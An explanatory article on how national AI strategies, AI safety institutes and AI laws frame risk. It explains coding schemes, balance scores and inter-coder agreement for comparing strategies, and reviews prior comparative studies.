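# How national AI strategies frame risk and what they leave unmentioned

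## National AI strategies, AI safety institutes and AI regulation

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out its national goals for artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to achieve them. Some governments call theirs an action plan, a strategic program or a policy framework. Canada published what most observers regard as the first one in 2017, and by the end of 2025, 95 countries had a strategy. Later in that period, governments also began to set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test the most capable AI systems, and to pass laws that put duties on companies that build or use AI.

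### What a strategy can and cannot bind

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 states for national AI strategies. They included only documents that dealt strictly with AI and covered the entire country. This excluded digital strategies, which treat AI as one technology among several, alongside broadband and online public services. It also excluded plans for one sector or one part of government, such as Canada's separate AI strategies for its federal public service and its armed forces.

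In practice the boundary is unclear. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the national audit offices of twelve countries compared their governments' preparations for AI, and EUROSAI, the European association of such offices, published the results as *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). Six of the twelve governments (Estonia, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Switzerland) had approved a dedicated strategy, and Albania was drafting one. Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia had included their AI goals in a broader digital strategy. Lithuania had a 2019 draft that the government never approved. The auditors, led by Israel's state comptroller, classified Israel as running a standalone initiative, while Faveri and Bhasin cite an Israeli strategy from 2024. The figure of 95 is therefore best read as approximate.

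Civil servants usually write a national AI strategy, most often in the ministry for the economy, science or digital affairs, and a cabinet or head of government approves it. Of the eleven countries that told auditors who was responsible for carrying out their strategy, eight had put a single body in charge, which in four cases was the authority for digital government. The other three relied mainly on a committee of several ministries. These arrangements probably affect what the strategies say. An economy ministry has reasons to see AI first as a source of growth, whereas a ministry of defense or justice might have put something else first.

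A national AI strategy can set targets, assign tasks to ministries and announce spending, but it normally cannot oblige companies to do anything, and nobody can sue a government for missing its targets. Even the money is uncertain until a budget provides it, and fewer than half of the twelve countries in the audit reported a clearly defined AI budget. Canada's new strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched in June 2026, is typical in its mix of firm numbers and loose commitments. According to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026), the government wants to raise AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 and create 250,000 AI-related jobs in five years. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, called the strategy high-level and light on timelines and details. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that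 its map of national strategies records what governments have published, which is evidence of intent and not of progress.

A law differs from a national AI strategy because an authority can enforce it. An ethics code differs from a strategy because it lists values without a plan, a budget or a responsible ministry. The best-known example is the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Their five values are inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Governments often borrow from such codes. Eight of the ten countries that answered the auditors on this point reported that their plans refer to all five values. Laws and strategies can also overlap, as in Japan, where a 2025 AI law requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI.

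### From three strategies to 95

China and Finland published their strategies in the same year as Canada. Faveri and Bhasin give a total of 49 countries with strategies by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. If the totals use the same definition, about twelve countries a year published a first strategy up to 2020, and nine or ten a year have done so since. The rate did not jump after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but most of the large economies already had a strategy by then, so fewer countries were left to write a first one.

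More than half of the new national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI, which lists Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica among the recent additions. The European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries have also published regional strategies.

Governments that adopted AI strategies early have been revising them. In *The second generation of national AI strategies*, Radu identified eight that issued an updated strategy or action plan between 2020 and 2022: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By 2025 most major economies had updated their strategies or were doing so. The newer strategies still cover research, skills and growth, but Faveri and Bhasin find that governments now give more weight to computing power, national control over data, the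 supply of specialists and safety frameworks.

Governments treat computing power and data as part of AI sovereignty, a state's ability to make its own decisions about the AI its people and institutions depend on. The usual argument for a publicly funded supercomputer is that a foreign supplier might cut off access because of export controls or a diplomatic dispute. Governments have spent heavily on supercomputers for this reason, though unevenly across regions. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, compared with 2 in South Asia.

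These additions put two different ideas of danger in the same document. Governments justify sovereign computing by the danger of lacking AI, and safety frameworks by the danger of AI itself. A government can hold both views without contradiction, but they call for different spending and institutions.

### What AI safety institutes do

AI safety institutes mainly evaluate AI models. Their staff give a model a series of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. They often weaken the model's safeguards and give it tools or internet access, because ordinary use may not show everything it can do.

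*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces these institutes to the United Kingdom. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, with around £100 million and soon dozens of researchers. The United States announced its own institute the same month, with a much smaller budget of $10 million, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three tested AI systems, researched the science of AI safety, helped develop technical standards, and cooperated with companies and with each other.

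None of the three had regulatory powers, and most of their successors have none either. The big exception is the EU's AI Office, which does similar testing but also enforces the EU's AI law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill.

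People disagree about whether an AI safety institute's lack of regulatory power is a flaw. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an institute with a purely non-regulatory mandate. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, report that interest groups there argue developers will cooperate more openly with a body separate from the regulators. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, objects that such an institute can find a dangerous capability and yet be unable to make the company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. If it criticizes too loudly, it may lose access to the next model. Both points seem right, so the existence of an institute is weak evidence of how tightly a government controls AI. An institute's purpose can also change quickly. In 2025 the Trump administration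 renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more weight on national security and competitiveness in its mission.

The institutes have had an international network since November 2024. In their founding statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) committed to working together on research, testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and including countries at all levels of development. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India has an institute but is not a member.

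In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and added that public trust is vital if people are to adopt AI. A year earlier the members had described their institutes first of all as a way to understand the risks of advanced AI and minimize harm. The public reason for the work now leans more on adoption, but the technical work has continued much as before. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 the network produced its first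 joint guidance, which is for outside organizations that test AI and covers topics such as how to choose benchmarks and how to keep the results of different evaluations comparable.

### Ways of regulating AI

A government that wants to influence how companies build and use AI can start with voluntary guidance, which recommends good practices that companies can legally ignore. Guidance is quick to write and easy to revise, but it works only on companies willing to follow it. It can also help companies comply with binding law, as the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to do.

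Legislators can also amend existing laws. In October 2025, for example, California extended its law on nonconsensual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Courts and regulators already know such laws, which is a considerable advantage, but an AI system may cause problems in an area with no suitable law to amend.

Legislators and regulators can also write rules for a single use of AI. A Utah law on mental health chatbots requires telling users that the chatbot is AI and bans advertising inside the conversation. In March 2025, Chinese regulators finalized rules that require companies to label AI-generated content.

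Finally, a legislature can pass one general law on AI. The EU's AI Act is the leading example. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for the providers of general-purpose models followed in August. But a general law need not be strict. The main purpose of Japan's is to promote AI research and use.

In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) arrived at a similar division after reading 129 enacted and unenacted texts from Europe, the United States and Canada. They separate overhauls of existing rules, new AI rules and "omnibus" laws, and exclude most voluntary guidance because they sought binding texts. They warn that these categories can overlap. Since 116 of the 129 texts were American, their scheme may fit other legal systems less well.

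The number of AI laws a country passes is a poor measure of how much it regulates. Stanford HAI counts 25 national AI-related laws in the United States between 2016 and 2025 and one in China, where regulators issued the binding labeling rules. A single broad act can also regulate more than dozens of narrow ones.

### Dates that all the countries share

Governments wrote their strategies at different times, and what they could reasonably have known about AI depends on the date. A few events affected nearly all of them:

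- **November 2022.** The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought general-purpose AI to a mass public.
- **November 2023, Bletchley Park.** The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit. All the participating governments signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable models, including deliberate misuse and failures of human control.
- **May 2024, Seoul.** Governments at the second summit agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the network of institutes grew out of that agreement.
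- **February 2025, Paris.** France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported.
- **February 2026, New Delhi.** India hosted the AI Impact Summit.

The summits' titles changed from safety to action to impact partly because of the hosts' priorities. Araujo and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that France was putting innovation ahead of safety in its approach to AI.

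All this makes it harder to judge how well a strategy predicts later policy. A government that warned about dangerous AI in its strategy might have set up an institute or passed a law because it believed the warning, or it might have set up the institute because its allies were doing so after the Bletchley summit. Every EU member state is subject to the AI Act, whatever its own strategy emphasizes. After an election, a new government may drop both the strategy's language and the institutions. For each country, the test is therefore whether someone who had read only its strategy could have predicted what the government later did from how it wrote about risk.

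## How to code whether AI reduces risks or creates them

Researchers have to code national AI strategies before they can compare what governments wrote about risk with what those governments did later. Coding means giving each passage of a text a label from a fixed list, so that other people can repeat the work and check it. The labels for these strategies come from the study of framing, which is how a writer selects and emphasizes parts of a subject so that readers see a particular problem and a particular answer.

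### What a frame does

Many researchers start from Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993), an article on political communication. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In American news during the cold war, for instance, a foreign civil war was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, "atheistic aggression" was the moral judgment, and US support for the other side was the remedy. One sentence can do several of these things, though many do none, and a frame need not include all four.

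Framing can change people's decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. The certain program was chosen by 72 percent of people when its outcome was described as 200 people saved, but by 22 percent when the same outcome was described as 400 people dead.

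A sentence from the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) illustrates the four functions: "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." The problem is that AI might develop more slowly than it could, and the cause is bureaucracy. The moral judgment comes from "far too important" and from "smother", which suggests killing. The remedy is only implied until the next sentence, where the government objects to sending federal AI money to states with burdensome AI rules.

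The sentence leaves out what the rules are for. Another writer could start from the same facts, a young technology and few laws, but argue that AI is far too dangerous to leave unsupervised at this early stage and propose the opposite remedy. Entman held that such omissions can matter as much as what a writer includes. The sentence does not represent the whole American plan, which also calls for research on how to control AI systems and for better ways to test them.

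### Four codes for statements about risk

The obvious scheme has two codes, one for passages in which AI lowers some danger and one for passages in which AI causes it. In practice a coder needs at least four:

- **AI reduces a risk.** In the foreword to the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), two ministers wrote that AI and data "help protect us from fraud and diagnose serious illness".
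- **AI creates a risk.** In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission gave the example of a self-driving car that misidentifies an object on the road and causes an accident.
- **The risk is falling behind.** In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that "the UK risks falling behind" advances in the United States and China.
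- **The risk is to adoption.** The European Commission wrote that lack of trust is "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI".

The British plan of 2025 shows the problem with using only two codes. Matt Clifford, who wrote it at Kyle's request, used the word "risk" in several senses. He judged that the risks of "underinvesting and underpreparing" seem much greater than those of doing too much. He wrote that the government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI". He also raised the idea of a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products that sector rules would otherwise prevent. Among these passages and Kyle's remark, only the one about protecting citizens clearly treats AI as the source of harm.

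A coder with only two codes could put Kyle's sentence under "AI reduces a risk", next to fraud and disease, because more AI would solve the problem he describes. But then a government that worries about its competitors would look like one that expects AI to make people safer. Another coder might see the word "risks" and choose "AI creates a risk", which is worse.

The distinction also matters for policy. Governments respond to the danger of lacking AI with sovereign computing and to the danger of AI itself with safety frameworks, but they draw opposite conclusions from the risk to adoption. The European Commission argued that regulation would build trust and so "speed up the uptake of the technology". The US government also named distrust, along with complex regulation and a lack of clear standards, as a reason why sectors such as health care adopt AI slowly, but it wanted a "try-first" culture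 and fewer rules. Coders should therefore record the remedy as well as the danger, so that two governments with opposite plans aren't coded the same way.

### Passages that are hard to code

Some sentences need two codes. The European Commission, for example, wrote in a single sentence that AI can make products safer and can also do harm. The simplest solution is to split the sentence and code each half.

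Splitting also works when people use AI against other AI. The US government expects AI to become more useful for both "cyber offense and defense", which splits into one statement that AI creates a risk and one that AI reduces a risk. A government's promise to use AI to detect fraud by criminals who clone voices with AI would also get both codes. The British sentence about fraud gets only "AI reduces a risk", because it does not mention fraudsters using AI. A coder may know that some fraudsters do, but adding causes that the writer left out would make the results depend on the coder's own opinions about AI.

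Passages about trust are harder to code. A coder can ask what the loss would be if the danger came true. If someone would be injured, cheated or treated unfairly, AI creates the risk. If the loss is that fewer people would use AI, the risk is to adoption. The European Commission described a risk to adoption when it called the trustworthiness of AI "a prerequisite for its uptake", but it also called building trust "a policy objective in itself" and listed harms to people at length. It evidently meant both, so a coder should judge each passage separately without trying to decide which motive was the real one.

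Careful coders could disagree about one passage in the American plan. The US government wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, and that this makes its behavior hard to predict. Many AI safety researchers would call that a source of danger, but the government wrote that it makes it "challenging to use advanced AI in defense" and in other areas where lives are at stake. The mention of lives supports the code "AI creates a risk". The next sentence supports "the risk is to adoption", because it is about using AI to its fullest potential in national security. The adoption code seems slightly better, but a coder should mark the passage as doubtful.

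Some risks fit none of the four codes. The European Commission warned of a "real risk of fragmentation in the internal market" if member states wrote their own AI rules. That danger comes from differences between laws, so the scheme also needs a code for other risks.

### Benefits, considerations and risks in Sweden

*Values, Benefits, Considerations and Risks of AI in Government* (Toll, Lindgren and colleagues, 2020) gives an unusually clear account of how such coding works. The researchers studied ten Swedish documents from 2017 and 2018 that came out of or fed into a government effort to map the uses of AI. The publishers included the government, the innovation agency Vinnova, the association of local authorities and a consulting firm. The documents ranged from 3 to 188 pages, and the government's national approach to AI had only 12.

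The researchers identified all 522 statements about the nature or use of AI and reduced each one to its main message. For example, a sentence about AI shortening the time it takes to handle a case became "Shortened lead times". They then assigned each message to one of four values from earlier research on digital government: efficiency, service to citizens, professionalism (which covers legality and accountability) and engagement (which covers democracy and participation). While doing this, they noticed that the statements also differed in how positive they were, so they went back and coded each one as a benefit, a consideration or a risk. Considerations were things public bodies should think about carefully when using AI, such as a shortage of skills or a law that might need to change.

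| Value | Benefits | Considerations | Risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 150 | 6 | 1 | 157 |
| Service | 84 | 12 | 2 | 98 |
| Professionalism | 37 | 155 | 36 | 228 |
| Engagement | 10 | 18 | 11 | 39 |
| Total | 281 | 191 | 50 | 522 |

(In their text, Toll and colleagues give 190 considerations. The cells of their chart add up to 191, which also fits the total of 522.)

Benefits outnumbered risks by more than five to one. Democracy and participation came up in only 39 statements, although the government's general digital agenda had presented citizen engagement as a benefit of digitalization. Almost nobody suggested that AI might make public services less efficient. The only risk under efficiency was "economic harm", which came from a sentence that also mentioned discrimination, lower trust and effects on democracy. The researchers split such lists into separate statements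 to avoid losing information. But a quick list of four dangers then counts four times, while a full page about one danger might count only once or twice.

The large middle category, considerations, matters even more. Toll and colleagues describe considerations as risks that have yet to mature, and the two are hard to tell apart. They coded one statement about job losses as a consideration and another, about junior lawyers whose work might disappear, as a risk. If all the considerations counted as risks, the documents would contain 241 risks and 281 benefits, and the strong optimism they found would mostly vanish. Counting them all probably goes too far, since many concern things like computing capacity, but it shows how much the result depends on one definition.

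The optimism also arose because the government had asked for an account of how AI could be useful, as Toll and colleagues acknowledge. The study is therefore better evidence about how to code such documents than about what Swedish officials thought of AI in general.

### A balance score

It is tempting to reduce a strategy to one number. Let C be the number of statements that AI creates a risk and R the number of statements that AI reduces a risk. The balance score is then

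(C − R) / (C + R)

The score runs from −1, when every counted statement presents AI as reducing a risk, to +1, when every one presents AI as creating a risk. It is undefined if a strategy contains neither kind. The formula excludes statements about falling behind and about adoption. The benefits in the Swedish study cannot be used as R, because most of them are about saving time or money or improving service, not reducing a risk.

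Here are three strategies, all invented:

| Invented strategy | Pages | AI creates (C) | AI reduces (R) | Falling behind | To adoption | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 | +0.20 |
| Y | 120 | 3 | 2 | 25 | 14 | +0.20 |
| Z | 40 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −0.50 |

X and Y both score +0.20, but X mentions AI lowering or raising some danger once every two pages, while Y does so once every 24 pages and is mostly about competition. Y's score is also more sensitive to a single coding decision. If a second coder moved one of its three "AI creates" statements to "AI reduces", the score would fall to −0.20. The same change in X would lower its score only to +0.10.

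The formula includes neither the severity of the risks nor the money committed to them, which can make the ranking of Z's government as the most complacent misleading. Suppose X's twelve warnings are about chatbots that give wrong answers, while Z's two are about engineered viruses and AI systems that escape human control, and only Z's government attached a budget and a responsible agency to both of its warnings. Most people would then say that Z's government takes danger more seriously. Researchers should therefore report severity and money separately, along with the four counts and the length of the document.

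Entman complained in 1993 that coders often add up positive and negative messages and draw conclusions about a text's dominant meaning without measuring how prominent each message is. Kyle's remark about falling behind is in the first paragraph of the British plan, while the passage about protecting citizens comes much later, in a part on regulation. A simple count gives them equal weight. Coders can partly correct for this by recording whether a statement appears in a foreword, a summary, a heading or the body of the text.

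Counting statements about benefits and risks also ignores how a government supports them. *Between Economic Benefits and Ethical Risks* (Lundgren, 2025), a master's dissertation about a later Swedish program for AI in public administration, found that officials assessed benefits in economic terms and risks in ethical ones. They put numbers on savings but did not properly evaluate what citizens would gain, and they discussed ethical harm to citizens but neglected its economic side. Readers may well give more weight to a sum of money than to a principle, however many statements there are of each kind.

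### Do two coders agree?

If two people code the same strategy and get different results, the counts are unreliable. The usual check is to have them code the same passages independently and compute Cohen's kappa, which measures their agreement after correcting for how often they would agree by chance.

Suppose two coders label the same 100 passages. The numbers are again invented. Each row shows how the second coder labeled the passages to which the first coder gave a certain code:

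| First coder | AI reduces | AI creates | Falling behind | To adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reduces | 36 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| AI creates | 2 | 18 | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| Falling behind | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| To adoption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Total (second coder) | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The coders agree on the passages along the diagonal: 36 + 18 + 17 + 9 = 80, so the observed agreement is 0.80. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two coders' shares for each code and add up the results: 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.28. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

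(0.80 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Under a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement.

Even so, nearly half of the disagreements are of one type. The first coder saw nine passages as "AI creates a risk" that the second saw as a risk to adoption, as one would expect from sentences like the American one about unpredictability. This changes the balance score, which is (30 − 40) / 70 = −0.14 using the first coder's counts and (20 − 40) / 60 = −0.33 using the second's. A respectable kappa therefore does not guarantee a stable score, so it helps to check where the coders disagree.

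Coders' agreement on rare subjects needs a separate check. If two coders each find five passages about loss of control among 100, but have only one of these in common, they still agree on 92 passages. In 91 of those, neither coder found anything about loss of control, and kappa is only 0.16. Researchers who publish one overall figure for agreement could easily miss this. Toll and colleagues published no such figure. They reported that only a small number of statements were difficult to classify, which is reassuring but does not show whether a second team would get the same counts.

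### Word counts, translation and language models

Counting how often the word "risk" appears is much faster than coding, and a computer gets the same total every time. But the total may have little to do with concern about AI. The American sentence about bureaucracy describes a danger without using the word. In another passage, the US government wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a guide called the AI Risk Management Framework. A word count would record that as one more mention of risk. The Swedish documents say that high-risk workplaces will no longer need people in them, and Toll and colleagues rightly coded this as a benefit.

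Translation also introduces errors. Swedish *säkerhet* means both safety and security, and so do German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan*. A translator has to choose, and the choice can turn a worry about accidents into a worry about attackers. All but one of the Swedish documents were in Swedish. In one passage translated by Toll and colleagues, the physicist Max Tegmark, known for his warnings about advanced AI, points to the need for research into "security and dependability". "Safety" would probably have been closer to what he meant. They also use "integrity" in a passage about handling personal data where an English-speaking official would have written "privacy", so a search for "privacy" would miss the passage. Coding in the original language is better. If that is impossible, someone who reads the language should at least check the passages on which the result depends.

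Large language models make it practical to code far more text than a few people could read. In *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, Zhumadilov used them to code strategies from 86 countries and checked the results against human judgment. A model can work in many languages, and if researchers change the definition of a code, they can rerun everything the same day, while human coders might need months.

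The errors to look for in a model's coding are mostly ones that people also make. A model may treat the word "risk" as a sign that AI creates the danger, or supply a cause that the writer never mentioned. But a model can repeat the same mistake in every document, and adding more countries will not average it out. Running the model twice does not replace a second coder, since both runs may share the mistake and agree almost perfectly. A better check is to have people code a sample without seeing the model's answers, then compute kappa between their codes and the model's. The sample should include extra passages on rare subjects and some from each language, because a model may code English strategies well but Amharic or Nepali ones badly.

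### When a missing subject counts as an omission

Any strategy leaves out most subjects, so an absence is meaningful only if there was some reason to expect the subject. For a fair test, researchers should list the subjects they expect before they start reading. A missing subject then counts as an omission if people knew about it when the government wrote the strategy, it fell within the document's scope, and no companion document covered it.

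A strategy's publication date matters most for newer dangers. It would be unfair to criticize a government for not discussing ChatGPT in 2019. But in 2021 the UK government listed work to "mitigate catastrophic risks" from AI among its planned actions. Governments that wrote strategies after that could have known that another government thought catastrophic risk worth including, and after the 2023 Bletchley summit it is hard to see how any could have overlooked the subject.

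The European Commission stated that its white paper did not address military AI, so a coder should not count the absence of autonomous weapons as an omission. The Commission did name criminal use as a risk in its opening paragraph, but explained in a footnote that measures against it were outside the paper's scope. A coder should record that the paper mentions this risk but offers no remedy. Deciding what a document covers is itself a framing choice, so it makes sense to keep a separate list of subjects that governments openly excluded. Otherwise a government could avoid any criticism by declaring a narrow scope.

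Companion documents are easy to overlook. The UK government wrote that its 2021 national AI strategy "does not stand alone" and listed related plans on data, cyber security, resilience and other subjects. It also promised a defense AI strategy within three months, but the UK Ministry of Defence did not publish its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) until the following June, about nine months after the national strategy. Someone who looked for British policy on military AI in early 2022 would have found only the promise. Researchers should therefore not count a promised document as coverage until it exists, and they should give the date on which they checked.

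A subject that a government mentions only briefly is not an omission either. Citizen engagement in the Swedish documents meets two of the conditions for an omission, because the government knew about it from its own digital agenda and it clearly belongs in a discussion of AI in public services. But the documents contain 39 statements about it, and Toll and colleagues point out that AI may be a poor tool for engaging citizens. It is more accurate to say that the subject received little attention, which is a weaker claim and means little without a comparison with other countries.

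## How governments frame AI across dozens of strategies

Researchers began publishing comparisons of national AI strategies around 2020. Most examined what role governments give themselves, what governments hope to gain from AI, or how politicians talk about the future, rather than where governments see danger. The results are still relevant to risk, but readers have to translate the studies' categories into the four codes: AI reduces a risk, AI creates a risk, the country is falling behind, or something threatens adoption.

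### Early readings

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, grouping the recurring themes and working out how they fit together. The four governments tell much the same story. They describe AI as a historic break or the heir to earlier great inventions, and they present its arrival as inevitable. They argue that their country must adopt AI because its rivals are doing so, and that the government must lead because the outcome is uncertain. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call for government leadership conflicts with the claim of inevitability, because a government has little to decide if nobody can stop AI.

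The governments described quite different futures. The German government concentrated on manufacturing and on ethical values such as self-determination. President Emmanuel Macron presented AI as a humanist project for France. The Trump administration wrote about free markets and American workers. The Chinese government wrote about social stability, with systems that would monitor society and give early warning of trouble.

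The passages that Bareis and Katzenbach quote relate AI to risk in several ways. The Chinese government presented AI as reducing risk, hoping it would help with an aging population and environmental limits. Macron presented it as creating risk, warning of technology as "a form of control authority". The US Department of Defense saw a risk in falling behind, fearing that without AI it would have "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". Bareis and Katzenbach grouped the first two kinds of passage as "hopes and fears" and did not count either, so their work cannot show which was more common. Their most useful result about risk concerns international competition, which they treated as a separate theme and found in all four countries.

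The choice of documents affects this comparison, though. The French material included a speech and a web page, and the American material included two defense strategies. A defense ministry can hardly avoid writing about rivals, so its warning is weak evidence of how the US government as a whole framed AI.

In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues studied 49 English-language documents from the European Union and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018. Six people coded the passages about governance and regularly compared their results. They found that the documents shared a concern that a few large companies controlled the development of AI. As a remedy, the documents proposed more public participation and a more active state that would both promote AI and guard against its dangers. Ulnicane and colleagues thought the documents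 contained too little about the weaknesses of this remedy, such as the chance that powerful interests could take over the public discussion. In their view, industry representatives largely dominated the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI.

The 49 documents are weaker evidence than they first seem that governments saw AI, or at least the AI industry, as a source of danger, because many came from consultancies, think tanks, professional associations and campaigning researchers. The clearest passages about concentrated power came from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and the European Economic and Social Committee, which gives the EU the views of civil society. Treating all 49 as government opinion would probably overstate how much governments worried about large companies.

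A passage from the French report shows how easily an analysis can lose track of whether a strategy presents AI as causing a problem or solving it. Cédric Villani, the mathematician and politician who led the work on the report, wanted to stop AI from reinforcing inequality and also to use AI to reduce it. The passage needs a code for each aim. Ulnicane and colleagues used it as an example of a policy of inclusion, which is accurate but doesn't distinguish between the two.

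Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, returned to the same 49 documents to ask what their writers thought AI was for. They expected it to bring economic growth and help solve large social problems. The US government repeated a forecast that AI could double annual growth by 2035 in the countries it covered, and a British parliamentary group expected AI to add £140 billion to the UK economy by 2034. These hopes came with a fear of falling behind. The European Commission wrote that European industry "cannot miss the train". The Commission also listed chronic disease, traffic deaths, climate change and cyberattacks among the social problems AI would help solve.

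These two answers roughly match the codes for falling behind and for AI reducing a risk. Ulnicane objects that the policy writers treated AI as a simple fix for problems that also need political and economic change, and that they never discussed whether growth and the social goals might conflict. Neither answer covers AI as a source of danger, because Ulnicane chose to study the aims of AI policy and set aside the passages on risks. The same 49 documents look optimistic in one article and full of controversy in the other only because the two articles address different questions.

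Governments also frame AI as either a danger to democracy or a remedy for its problems. In *The political imaginary of national AI strategies*, Paltieli read the strategies of several democratic governments as political texts and argued that they present AI as a way to overcome some of democracy's existing problems. Macron feared nearly the reverse. Paltieli's interpretation shows that this frame exists and how it works, but not how much of the strategies it takes up. The Swedish documents that Toll and colleagues coded contained little about democracy. Those documents covered public administration in a single country, so they do not refute Paltieli, but they suggest that a striking idea may fill only a few sentences.

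### Topic models and counts of measures

Later researchers used larger samples and relied more on computers. Guenduez and Mettler (2023), in *Strategically constructed narratives on artificial intelligence*, analyzed AI policies from 33 countries with a structural topic model. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together, such as "hospital", "patient" and "diagnosis", without anyone listing the topics in advance. The structural version also uses facts about each document, such as its country and year. They combined the model with a qualitative analysis of the stories in the texts. They found six common narratives, whose prominence varied over time and between countries. They also identified four roles that governments wanted to play: enabler, leader, regulator and user.

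A topic model is badly suited to detecting whether a strategy presents AI as a danger or as protection against one. "AI helps banks catch fraudsters" and "AI helps fraudsters cheat banks" contain almost the same words, so a model would probably assign them to the same topic. Researchers can correct this by reading the passages, but only if they look for the difference. Guenduez and Mettler were interested in whether governments minimize the risks of AI or exalt its opportunities. Both kinds of rhetoric make AI look attractive, so this distinction does not show whether a strategy treats AI as a danger or as protection.

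Other researchers combined a topic model with close reading of 31 strategies. They listed 13 functions of the state, including research, skills, regulation and national security, and grouped them under three themes: development, control and promotion. Every strategy contained all three themes, in different proportions. A government may want control because it worries about AI or because foreign companies own the technology. National security is also ambiguous, since AI can help both attackers and defenders.

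*Policy and Regulation Narratives of Artificial Intelligence* (Richet, Dutot and colleagues) analyzes 936 national and regional policies from 70 countries and regions, an average of about 13 each, and derives three dimensions of government discourse. Such a collection describes AI policy as a whole better than a set of strategies does, but it makes it harder to judge what a government chose to put in its main document.

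Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, studied the policy measures planned by 22 countries and the EU, all of which had a comprehensive AI strategy by the end of 2020. With trained assistants, they identified 1,829 measures, about 80 per strategy, and classified the instruments in them, such as laws, public investments, tax breaks, advisory councils and quality labels. Public investment was by far the most common instrument.

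They then compared each strategy with four ideal types:

- An **entrepreneurial state** invests in AI and shapes its development.
- A **market-oriented state** leaves most decisions to companies and offers them incentives.
- A **regulatory state** relies on laws and oversight bodies.
- A **self-regulation-promoting state** encourages industry to set its own rules.

Djeffal and colleagues scored each strategy from 0 to 1 for every type. They call a score of 0.70 or more a strong fit and say that one just above 0.50 means little. Ten strategies fit both the entrepreneurial and the regulatory type, and six fit both the market-oriented and the self-regulation-promoting type. They concluded that governments differ mainly in how active they want to be. Most governments that planned to promote AI also planned to regulate it, which counts against the common idea that governments must choose between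 the two.

However, a high regulatory score is poor evidence that a government feared AI. The laws Djeffal and colleagues counted included immigration rules to attract skilled workers. Indonesia had the highest regulatory score, 0.90, but a below-average share of measures that referred to responsibility for AI's effects on society. The EU scored only 0.51, although the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a few months after the sample ended.

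### Four clusters that cut across the blocs

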